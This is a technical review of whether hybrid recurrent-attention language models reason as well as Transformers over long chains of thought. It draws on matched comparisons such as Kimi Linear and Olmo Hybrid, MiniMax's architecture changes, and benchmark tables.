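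Two points can't show whether a curve is flattening, and these two differ in more than the budget. The 40K version is an earlier stage of the same training run. To continue training, MiniMax removed the problems that the 40K model solved easily and added harder ones. It then raised the limit by 8,000 tokens each time the text quality had stabilized and the longest chains were reaching the limit. Some of the gain must come from the extra training. The average chain on AIME and LiveCodeBench was a little over 20,000 tokens, so many chains probably never reached the smaller limit.

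The same report lists two versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Transformer. The original, with a 32K limit, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AIME 2025. The updated version, with a 64K limit, scored 91.4% and 87.5%. These gains are much larger than MiniMax-M1's, but DeepSeek had also retrained its model, so the difference is weak evidence about attention. MiniMax later went back to full attention, but these scores don't show why.

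### Where extra length stops paying

Lorup forced the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B to answer at intervals during its chain of thought, which shows how accuracy grows within a single model as the chain gets longer. On a mixed set of problems, accuracy leveled off before 32K tokens. On the hard set, it reached 73.2% at 32K and rose a little more after that.

Lorup then trained the model to use shorter reasoning by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. The resulting model, Concise-9B, used about a third fewer tokens and was just as accurate at a 32K limit. When both models could continue to 80K, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, and 15 of those were in competition mathematics. This is good evidence that a hybrid can benefit from reasoning beyond 32K tokens. The study includes one Transformer, Olmo-3-7B-Think, but only as a second test of the shortening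 method, so it has no Transformer curve to compare with the hybrid's.

Raising the length limit can help even though long chains are often wrong. When two of Qwen3.5-9B's chains on the same hard problem disagreed and one was right, the shorter one was right 60% of the time. Transformers show a similar pattern. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts answers to 500 MATH problems by length into ten equal groups. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest group was only a few points below its peak. Models write more on problems that are hard for them, so a recurrent model can be least accurate on its longest chains without forgetting anything.

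Using more tokens also seems to improve accuracy by a similar amount across architectures, though different tests limit the comparison. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, a hybrid, uses about 2.5 times fewer tokens at its medium effort setting than at its regular one and loses roughly 7% in accuracy. The Transformer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained about nine points from a similar increase in tokens.

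### How long generations fail

Developers of hybrids report repetition more often than any other failure. During reinforcement learning, MiniMax-M1 sometimes fell into long loops on hard prompts. A looping model gives each next token a probability close to 1, so the developers stopped any chain with 3,000 consecutive tokens above 99% probability. Later, the ends of long chains turned into garbled text. *MiniMax-M1* attributes this to wrong answers, which grew longer faster than correct ones and so concentrated the training penalty on the last part of the chain. This fault in the training method could also affect a Transformer.

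Cutting a chain short can raise accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid model that also handles images and video. Stopping its reasoning at about 13,000 tokens instead of 16,384 raised its score from 80.3 to 82.8 on a visual mathematics test and from 67.5 to 70.3 on video questions, with almost no change on the easiest tests. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports similar gains from limits between 2K and 12K tokens. Both reports suggest that the limit ends repetitive loops and trims needless reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from chains that would otherwise have run out of tokens before answering. Loops aren't unique to recurrent layers, since Rawat and colleagues found them in most of the failed chains they examined, including those of a Transformer.

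Training on chains of thought can also weaken the recall that long chains depend on. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter hybrid on mathematical reasoning raised its MATH-500 score from 17.6% to 39.8%, but its accuracy at finding an item hidden in 256K tokens of text fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Ordinary instruction training instead raised that accuracy to 78.4%. The proposed explanation is that each reasoning step depends mostly on recent ones, so the training signal for looking far back fades exponentially with distance. At 32K tokens, closer to the length of real chains, the 9B model improved from 64.2% to 89.0%, but another hybrid, Jet-Nemotron-2B, dropped from 95.6% to 57.8%.

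A recurrent model could also forget the question. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that linear layers take far longer than attention to learn to recall their input, and that hybrids will need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. But the question comes first, and Jelassi and colleagues found that this order suits Mamba. None of these studies directly measures how often a model forgets its question.

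### A converted model beside its own teacher

*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between matched models. It replaces 27 of the 36 attention layers in each of two Transformers, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, with Gated DeltaNet. Each hybrid is then trained to imitate the Transformer it was made from, so the two models in each pair have the same size and original training.

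Students that trained only on fixed texts tended to collapse in long generations, repeating themselves or drifting into unrelated prose. Raje and colleagues explain that a student's error enters its state and affects every later token, and that training on fixed texts never exposes the student to the states its own mistakes produce. They therefore had the student generate its own chains, at first 512 tokens long and eventually 32K, while the teacher scored every token. After 400 million training tokens, a Qwen3 student trained this way scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with about 17% for students that learned from fixed texts or from the teacher's chains.

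The table gives the results after 2 billion such tokens, in percent. The retrieval score averages tests with texts of 4K to 32K tokens.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Its hybrid student | MiMo-7B | Its hybrid student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, one sample | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
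| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, one sample | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@8 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 |

Both students matched their teachers at retrieval but scored 8 to 23 points lower on AIME with one sample. Failure to find a single item in a long text can't explain that gap. Eight samples closed much of it, so the students could still solve many of the problems, but less reliably.

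Chain length is probably not the whole explanation either, since the Qwen3 student also lost 9 points on GSM8K, whose solutions are short. AIME scores were still climbing when training stopped, which leaves open how much of the gap belongs to the architecture. (The paper also gives somewhat lower AIME scores for the same students in another comparison, so differences of a few points mean little.)

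### The missing curve

No published test appears to plot accuracy against chain length for a recurrent or hybrid model and a Transformer of the same size and training. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) comes closest, with a toy comparison of a one-head linear-attention model and a two-head softmax model. Both models stayed stable on chains longer than any they had seen when training included enough reasoning steps, but their errors grew quickly with chain length when it included an intermediate number.

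A proper test would need at least two models that differ only in their layers, and preferably a third that is purely recurrent. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are good candidates because their reasoning versions had closely matched training. All the models should be trained with the same maximum chain length, because that length mattered so much for M1 (Mamba). Researchers could then force answers at regular intervals up to 128K tokens, as Lorup did up to 32K, and record how many chains had started to loop. At the same points, they could ask each model to restate the problem to check whether it still retained the question.

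Cutting off a model's thinking can distort the result. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that a hybrid model whose thinking was cut off sometimes reasoned at length in the final answer instead, or kept thinking after the marker that ends the thinking section. Including shortened chains in training fixed this, and both models in a comparison would need the same training.

The test would also need many problems. Lorup's comparison of two models had an uncertainty of about 1.9 points either way on 1,276 hard problems. Reducing that to one point would take roughly 4,500 problems, and AIME has 30 a year.

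## Do hybrids match Transformers when everything else is held equal?

Hybrids and Transformers that differ only in their layers are rare. Most published comparisons use models that different developers trained on different data. Two teams, Moonshot AI's Kimi team (Kimi Linear) and the Allen Institute for AI (Olmo Hybrid), have trained both kinds of model themselves and kept nearly everything else the same.

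### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Training alone can greatly change a model's scores. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a hybrid of KDA and full-attention layers with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. After ordinary pre-training, Yandex trained the model further on reasoning examples and recorded tool use. Its pass@32 on AIME 2026 rose from 33.3% to 96.7% with no change to its layers.

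The amount of training matters too. Merrill and colleagues ran the same mathematics tests on several base models, meaning models that haven't yet had instruction training:

| Model | Type | Training tokens | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Transformer | 36 trillion | 67.2 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | hybrid | 12 trillion | 65.7 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | hybrid | 6 trillion | 55.1 |
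| Olmo 3 7B | Transformer | 6 trillion | 54.6 |

Olmo Hybrid and the Transformer Olmo 3, which had nearly the same training, are half a point apart. Comparisons across model families show much larger gaps in opposite directions, with the Transformer Qwen3 12 points ahead of Olmo Hybrid and the hybrid Falcon-H1 11 points ahead of Olmo 3.

A fair comparison needs models of equal size (for mixture-of-experts models, in both total and active parameters) trained on the same text at every stage, including the reasoning examples used after pre-training. Both models also need equally careful tuning. Using identical settings can be unfair, because a learning rate chosen for attention may suit recurrent layers badly. The Transformer should be as good as one a developer would actually deploy, and each model needs generation settings that work for it. A claim about inference-time reasoning also needs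 scores at several chain lengths and sample counts.

### Kimi Linear

Zhang and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One model uses full attention in every layer, in the form of multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored keys and values. In the other two, three of every four layers are recurrent. One of these models uses Gated DeltaNet for its recurrent layers, and the other, Kimi Linear, uses KDA.

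The ratio of three KDA layers to one attention layer was chosen by training smaller models with 653 million active parameters. These were compared on perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. On text unlike the training data, full attention scored 5.77 and the three-to-one hybrid 5.65, a difference of about 0.02 in loss. Hybrids with seven KDA layers per attention layer scored 5.70, and those with fifteen scored 5.82, worse than full attention. On the training text, the fifteen-to-one hybrid still scored better than full attention (9.34 against 9.45), so the shortage of attention hurt performance only on unfamiliar text.

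These are some of the results for the 48-billion-parameter models, in percent:

| Test | Stage | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | pre-training | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K | pre-training | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH | pre-training | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | fine-tuning | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500 | fine-tuning | 80.8 | 83.0 | 81.2 |
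| AIME 2025 | fine-tuning | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| PolyMath (English) | fine-tuning | 41.3 | 41.5 | 43.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | fine-tuning | 25.1 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | fine-tuning | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |

Across 34 pre-training, fine-tuning and long-context tests, Kimi Linear beat full attention on 28, tied on one and lost on five, although Zhang and colleagues claim a sizeable margin on every task. The margins are largest on knowledge and science, and small in mathematics. On AIME 2025, each model made 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, so Kimi Linear's 0.7-point lead comes to about 13 more correct answers out of 1,920. Random variation between samples could shift either score by about that much.

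Kimi Linear outperformed full attention at 128K tokens only when Zhang and colleagues left position encoding out of its attention layers, as NVIDIA does. Without the encoding, the hybrid averaged 54.5 over eight tests, compared with 52.2 for full attention. With the usual rotary encoding in those layers, it averaged 51.8.

### Learning mathematics by trial and error

Of the Kimi experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics comes closest to testing long chains. Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear and the full-attention model on the same problems, with the same algorithm and settings. In reinforcement learning a model learns from chains it wrote itself, so a recurrent layer that corrupts its state during long generations should do badly. Both models began with similar accuracy on the training problems, but Kimi Linear's accuracy rose faster and the gap kept widening. Kimi Linear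 also improved faster and further on MATH-500 and AIME 2025.

This is the best published evidence that a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers can learn to reason at least as well as a matched Transformer. It is less clear whether the result applies to long chains, because the curves plot accuracy against training progress. Kimi Linear may have made better use of long chains, or it may have learned faster from chains of ordinary length. The scores are also low. The AIME 2025 plot in Zhang and colleagues runs from 10% to 25%, while the hybrid Falcon-H1R-7B, with far more reasoning training, scored 83.1% on the same exam. A model scoring below 25% may fail most problems because it lacks the mathematics, regardless of how much its memory can hold. With one curve per model, we also can't tell how much two runs of the same model would differ.

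Kimi Linear also uses less memory and generates long outputs faster than the full-attention model. Its KV cache is up to 75% smaller, and at a million tokens it generated a token in 1.84 milliseconds, compared with 11.48 for the full-attention model, a 6.3-times speedup. Part of that speedup comes from the larger batches that the smaller cache allows. With a single sequence, the speedup at a million tokens was 2.2 times. At 128K tokens it was about 4 times, and at 4K the speeds were similar, so a chain of 32K tokens should gain much less than 6.3 times. The much larger Kimi K3 has almost the same ratio of KDA to attention layers, with 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers according to LMSYS (2026).

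### Olmo Hybrid and its twin

Olmo Hybrid's baseline, Olmo 3 7B, uses sliding-window attention with a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers and full attention in the rest. Merrill and colleagues replaced only the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, using the extended range of β. The experiment therefore compares Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention, not with full attention. The hybrid has slightly fewer and narrower heads, which kept it close to the baseline in size (7.0 billion parameters against 6.8 billion) and training speed.

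The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of pre-training, it scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) and lower in programming (17.1 to 19.6). After mid-training, a further stage on selected data, it scored about a point higher in both. The comparison is less exact after pre-training, because Merrill and colleagues mid-trained the hybrid on a slightly different data mixture with twice the batch size.

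On RULER at 64K tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but part of this 14.1-point lead came from position encoding. When both models used the same method of extending the rotary encoding to longer texts, the hybrid scored 76.9, a lead of 6.0 points. The other 8.1 points came from removing the encoding, which Merrill and colleagues tried only on the hybrid.

To check that the efficiency gain wasn't particular to one run, Merrill and colleagues trained a Transformer, a hybrid and a pure Gated DeltaNet model at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of text each. They used the same data and settings for all three designs and fitted the formula

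L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A smaller B means that the model gets more out of each token. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. If the other terms were equal, the hybrid would need (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22), or about 57%, of the Transformer's tokens to reach the same loss. The differences in A and E were too small to separate from noise.

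Zhang and colleagues ran a similar study with models of 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters. Kimi Linear reached the same loss as full attention with 1.16 times less computation. This result is credible because they tuned the Transformer carefully at every size and used the same settings for the hybrid without retuning. The two studies disagree about the trend. Merrill and colleagues project that the saving in tokens grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, while Zhang and colleagues' curves move slightly closer together as computation increases. Both projections extend far beyond the sizes the teams trained.

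### What the theory predicted

Merrill and colleagues tested lookups and ordered updates separately, as well as together in the pointer-swapping task. For the separate tests, the model had to predict the value checked at the end of a short generated program. One kind of program repeatedly reassigns five variables, and another asks for one entry in a list of bits.

The results matched the theory. The Transformer failed as the number of reassignments grew. The pure Gated DeltaNet model fell to 67.6% accuracy on a list of 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%. The hybrid handled both kinds of program. Restricting β to its ordinary range removed much of the hybrid's advantage, lowering its accuracy to 36.3% after 128 reassignments and to 57.0% on the hardest version of the pointer-swapping task.

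A related theorem covers models that can add blank tokens to their input when answering. These tokens carry no information but give the model more positions to compute in. With enough of them, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, including deciding whether a long nested logical formula is true, while a Transformer stays within TC⁰. So in theory, blank tokens help a hybrid more than a Transformer, though written reasoning steps narrow the difference.

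*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) analyzes models that write out intermediate steps. Its limits for Transformers do not depend on an unproven conjecture, unlike those in the Olmo Hybrid theory. If its conclusion about shorter scratchpads holds for trained models, a hybrid should match a Transformer's accuracy with fewer written tokens, at least on problems that mix lookups with ordered updates.

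It's less obvious why the ability to follow reassigned variables should help a model learn general knowledge from less text. Merrill and colleagues explain it by treating language modeling as a very large number of small tasks, each learned once the model has seen enough examples. An architecture can represent some of these tasks exactly but can only approximate others, for example with a large lookup table, which takes more examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hybrid can represent every task, while a Transformer can represent only four fifths of them and needs ten times as many examples to learn the rest. The Transformer's B would then be 0.8 + 0.2 × 10^0.22, or 1.13, times the hybrid's, which matches the measured ratio. Many other combinations give the same result, so the match shows only that the proposed mechanism could produce an effect of the right size.

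One of Merrill and colleagues' own experiments counts against the idea that the hybrid's advantage came from state tracking. If it did, restricting β should have hurt the language models as it hurt the small models on programs. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid averaged 0.667 bits per byte (lower is better) on mathematics, programming and question answering with the restricted β and 0.669 with the extended one, while the Transformer averaged 0.682. They acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may help in some other way. The choice of recurrent layer did matter, since a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers averaged 0.698 at this size, worse than the Transformer.

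### The reasoning versions

Merrill and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo Hybrid on long reasoning chains, using the Olmo 3 recipe plus some tool-use examples. The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell behind in mathematics.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 | +5.6 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 47.0 | +1.2 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 93.8 | −0.6 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 37.8 | 35.1 | −2.7 |
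| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 | −3.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 55.1 | −2.8 |

Each gap is small, and 3.4 points on AIME is about one problem. But the hybrid scores lower on all four mathematics tests, even though its base model was slightly better at mathematics than Olmo 3's. These models solve more than half of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with about a fifth for the Kimi models after fine-tuning, so their scores are better evidence about performance on hard problems that need long chains of reasoning.

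Merrill and colleagues suspect that the software and the reasoning examples, which the institute had developed with Transformers in mind, put the hybrid at a disadvantage. One common speed optimization sharply lowered the hybrid's scores. Storing the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers restored them to a similar level, which suggests that small rounding errors built up as the state was repeatedly updated. A Transformer is less exposed to this because it computes each key and value once and doesn't update them. Switching the optimization off also restored the scores, but it made the hybrid slower than Olmo 3 at 32K tokens.

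Both causes are plausible, and a developer could fix them. But weaker recall over a long chain would produce the same pattern. The table gives only one score per test, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Why better loss isn't enough

Much of the case for hybrids rests on prediction loss, which can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Yandex tested its design choices one after another, training each configuration from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Ranking the models by loss on held-out training documents agreed with ranking them by benchmark scores only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to between 87% and 94% when Yandex measured loss on text selected for the purpose, such as code or relevant web pages. This weakens any argument that infers better reasoning from a 0.02 improvement in loss alone. The Olmo and Kimi teams also ran benchmarks, which mostly agree with their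 loss measurements except on long mathematical reasoning.

Comparing models on a single attempt can also be misleading. On LiveCodeBench, Yandex's model solved 60.4% of problems with one attempt, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, solved 51.9%. With eight attempts per problem, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports 82.9% and 82.1%, which narrows the gap from 8.5 points to 0.8. The two models differ in size and training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about KDA. But the Olmo and Kimi results are also single-attempt averages, so they may not predict coverage.

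### Accuracy against samples and chain length

Some of the missing measurements would need no new training. To get a stable average, Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem on AIME 2025 and 32 on HMMT, another competition exam, from three models with the same training. Those answers could be used to estimate coverage at one, two, four or eight samples with the usual pass@k formula, and to test majority voting. This would show whether full attention and the two hybrids gain equally from extra samples, though the estimates would be rough at 21% accuracy on 30 problems.

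Hartl and colleagues made a controlled comparison, but only among hybrids. They trained models of 400 million parameters on the same code, each with attention in three of its 24 layers and a different kind of recurrent layer in the other 21. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with up to 64 samples per problem. The model with xLSTM layers, a gated recurrent design, led at every number of samples. Its lead over the next-best model at 64 samples was 1.43 points after 20 billion training tokens and 0.90 points after 100 billion. Adding a model with attention in all 24 layers would test whether Transformers gain more from sampling.

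Forcing the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid to answer at intervals along their reasoning chains would also help to explain the hybrid's deficit in mathematics. If the hybrid already trails by about three points when both must answer after 2,000 tokens, the fine-tuning data or the software is the more likely cause. If the two are level at 2,000 tokens and the hybrid falls behind between 10,000 and 30,000, the recurrent state is the first thing to investigate.

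## What happened when laboratories built large reasoning models this way?

No published study appears to compare a recurrent hybrid with a matched Transformer above 48 billion parameters. At larger sizes, the evidence is which models companies chose to build and how those models performed. MiniMax trained a very large hybrid with linear attention, then returned to full attention. Moonshot AI moved from full attention to a hybrid, releasing the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026.

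### MiniMax's bet on linear attention

The journalist Li Na describes how MiniMax came to try linear attention in a large model in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* ("Why do Kimi and DeepSeek appear in the same model architecture diagram?", 2026). Zhong Yiran had worked on linear attention since 2021 and had tested it in models of up to 15 billion parameters. In late 2023, Zhong was looking for a company willing to test it with hundreds of billions, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, agreed. Zhong thought the chance of success was close to 99%, but guessed that Yan would put it closer to half. The project would take more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

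A 15-billion-parameter model with only linear attention came close to a Transformer. Larger versions had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, so MiniMax added back one full-attention layer for every seven lightning-attention layers. Zhong later described the hybrid as a fallback. MiniMax ran about 3,700 smaller pre-training experiments before starting the full run in mid-2024. The resulting model, MiniMax-01, came out in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters and a context of up to 4 million tokens. The reasoning model, MiniMax-M1, followed later that year with thinking budgets of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens.

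### The loss that benchmarks missed

In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active for each token, and full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led its pre-training, explained the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

While developing MiniMax-01, the company used common tests, including MMLU, MATH and LongBench, which covers long texts. The hybrid and smaller hybrids did as well on them as full attention. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several facts or intermediate results to reach an answer. Sun gives no scores for this and doesn't say at what size the gap appeared.

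A hybrid could plausibly fail here, because Ye and colleagues proved that a model with too few full-attention layers can't do a long series of dependent lookups in one pass, at least on extremely long prompts. Writing out each lookup should help, but Sun doesn't say whether the models in these tests did that.

MiniMax then developed a proxy metric, a test that takes little compute and is meant to predict performance on tasks that take much more, and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. Sun was not reassured, because a model tuned on a proxy can do well on it and still be worse at the real task, particularly at a larger size. The hybrid might also have weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for. Sun writes that "we haven't run those experiments yet."

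Li Na's account makes this worry more convincing, because the same thing had already happened twice by then. The 15-billion-parameter model looked fine until larger ones failed at retrieval. MiniMax fixed only that weakness, by adding full-attention layers, and the new design looked fine until it failed at multi-hop reasoning.

Finding the next weakness also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a Transformer solves 50% of a set of hard problems and a hybrid solves 48%. Telling that difference from chance takes about 4,800 problems per model. If each answer is 32,768 tokens long, each model has to generate about 157 million tokens. If each problem is an agent task of a million tokens, each model has to generate 4.8 billion. A developer would have to repeat this for every design it considered. Sun adds that architectures respond differently to different data and optimizers, so an experiment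 on last month's data could give the opposite result on today's.

Sun's other reasons are practical. Linear attention has less mature training and serving software, is more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and is harder to combine with caching.

### What MiniMax measured for M2

The numbers MiniMax did publish are for a different design. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a hybrid of full and sliding-window attention. MiniMax switched from full attention to the hybrid partway through pre-training, then continued for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied the share of windowed attention and tried mixing the two types within layers and across them.

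These are some of the results. The first four rows come from pre-training and the rest from after fine-tuning.

| Test | What it tests | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition-style mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | finding the most common words in a text | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | the same in a longer text | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB | translating a rare language from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
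| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software issues | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | customer service with tools | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | customer service with tools | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The full-attention and windowed versions tied at mathematics and on the shorter text, but the windowed version fell far behind on the longer text. Full attention did better on five of the seven agent tests. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* calls the results more nuanced than a simple win for full attention.

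The equal AIME scores are the most relevant result for long chains of thought. A model that can read the early part of its chain with only some of its attention solved as many competition problems as one that can read it with all of its attention. This agrees with Aghajohari and colleagues, who found that a Transformer could solve such problems while keeping only the last 4K tokens of its reasoning. Agent tasks are different because an early search result or error message may be needed again much later.

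Sun attributes the failure at long range to the timing of the conversion. Attention heads that find and copy earlier text form early in pre-training, and later training hardly changes them. A developer could convert only the other heads, but MiniMax found it nearly impossible to identify all the heads that do this copying. If Sun is right, a model trained as a hybrid from the start might do better, but the experiment doesn't test that.

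M2's published results don't test recurrent layers. In the Olmo experiments, replacing sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet raised the score on RULER at 64K tokens. So M2's results are good evidence against converting a partly trained Transformer to sliding windows for agent work, but weak evidence against hybrids with Gated DeltaNet or KDA.

It is also unclear whether returning to full attention made M2 better at mathematics than M1. M1, a hybrid, scored 76.9% on AIME 2025 with its larger thinking budget. Both versions of M2 in the table scored 86.7% with about a fifth as many active parameters. Because the windowed version did as well as the full-attention version, better training is the more likely cause of the improvement, though the windowed version had also started with full attention.

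### The case that M2 proves less than it seemed to

Many readers took MiniMax's reversal as proof that efficient attention doesn't work at scale. Within days, Scholak (2025) argued in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that it showed only that efficient attention wasn't ready for production. Scholak's team builds hybrids and so had an interest in the answer, but it had run into the same software problems, and Scholak thought MiniMax had made the right choice for its size and schedule. LMSYS came to a similar conclusion and called the decision pragmatic.

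Scholak argues that the choice between full attention and a hybrid depends on the workload. For a single long chain of thought, a developer can keep full attention and delete old reasoning along the way, as Aghajohari and colleagues did. Memory use then stays constant, so there is little reason to take on the risks of a hybrid. M2, however, keeps its earlier reasoning across the turns of a conversation and does worse without it. Tens of thousands of reasoning tokens can accumulate this way, and with full attention each new turn takes more compute than the last. Scholak expects hybrids to eventually do better on this kind of workload.

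Scholak also thinks MiniMax overlooked a way to choose which layers keep full attention. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron trains a network in which each layer can switch between full, sliding-window and linear attention, then searches for the best arrangement within a compute budget. A 36-layer model with 3 full-attention, 7 sliding-window and 26 linear layers has about 30.5 billion possible arrangements. The search measures which layers matter. But NVIDIA had shown this method only on models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, and M2 is 57 times the size of the larger one.

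Scholak's post mistakenly describes the failed conversion as a change from full attention to lightning attention. Sun and the M2 report both describe a change to sliding windows, so the failure isn't evidence against linear attention. MiniMax's case against linear attention at scale therefore rests on Sun's description of the multi-hop deficit, which includes no numbers. The lack of numbers is no reason to doubt the deficit, since MiniMax had spent most of its research budget on linear attention and had every reason to want it to work. But other developers can't tell how large the loss was, or whether one attention layer in four would have prevented it.

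The day after Scholak's post, Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, which matched or beat full attention on most tests. Scholak welcomed it but pointed out that M2 was about five times larger, so the question of scale was still open.

### MiniMax leaves full attention again

MiniMax's M3, released in June 2026, has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, according to its model card. It uses sparse attention, which divides the KV cache into blocks and includes only those relevant to the current query in the full calculation. According to The Decoder, a preliminary step selects these blocks.

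At a context of one million tokens, M3 uses a twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation and generates text more than 15 times as fast. MiniMax reports that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in its experiments. It doesn't name the exceptions, though Sun's argument gives a reason to ask what they are.

Li Na attributes the change to agents. In MiniMax-01's time, a long context meant a book or a large report that the model read once. An agent's context is a work history that grows with each search, tool result and error message. In one of MiniMax's demonstrations, M3 spent about 24 hours speeding up a matrix-multiplication program. It made 1,959 tool calls and 147 submissions, of which the 145th was the best. Full attention takes far more computation over a history like that than over a single question.

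MiniMax has therefore stopped using recurrence, at least in its main models. It had objected that it couldn't predict which abilities a model would lose, and sparse attention can at least return to a token it skipped. M3's results don't always test that advantage, though. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, MiniMax's setup discards the entire history whenever the history passes 64K tokens.

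### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, a context of one million tokens, and about three KDA layers for every full-attention layer. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, about 58 times the size of the model that Zhang and colleagues compared with full attention.

K3 included many other changes. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Attention Residuals, which Raschka says add about 4% to the cost of training, let a layer draw selectively on earlier outputs. K3's mixture-of-experts layers run 16 of 896 subnetworks for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model, Kimi K2, and attributes the gain to these changes, KDA and better training data.

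KDA probably accounts for a modest share of that. Zhang and colleagues measured a 1.16-fold advantage for Kimi Linear over full attention. If the same advantage held at K3's size and the gains multiply, everything else would have to supply a factor of about 2.2. K3's results can't confirm this, because Moonshot AI made all the changes together.

K3 always reasons before it answers, and users can set the effort to low, high or max. According to arxiviq's summary, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train separate versions for general, agent and coding tasks at each effort level, then distilled them into one model. Users can therefore scale reasoning at inference time with an ordinary setting, in a model where three-quarters of the layers are recurrent. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports scores only at max effort, so it doesn't show how much each effort level adds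 to performance.

### How K3 compares with the strongest closed models

The table compares K3's results on some tests of reasoning and long tasks with those of two closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| HLE, without tools | very hard expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
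| HLE, with tools | the same | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| DeepSWE | software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line tasks | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
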